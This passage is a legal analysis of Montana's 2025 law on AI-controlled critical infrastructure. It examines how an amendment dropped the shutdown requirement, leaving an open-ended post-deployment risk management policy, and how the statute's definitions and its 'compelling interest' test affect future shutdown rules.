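The deleted clauses come close to good engineering practice, since they required a fallback and reflected the fact that a shutdown can itself cause disruption. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The bill's short title was not updated, and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the signed bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

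The remaining duty is in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). A deployer does not have to write the policy until "after deploying the system", and the section sets no deadline, so a utility could connect a learned controller first and plan for its failure later. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

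The version the Montana Legislature enacted does not define "consequential decision", and it excludes AI intended for a narrow procedural task. A utility could argue that adjusting a transformer every few minutes is such a task. An opponent could reply that the adjustments together determine whether a town has power.

The Act may make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. It requires state and local restrictions on the use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest. The enacted law replaced that item with only the risk management policy, although its list is not exhaustive.
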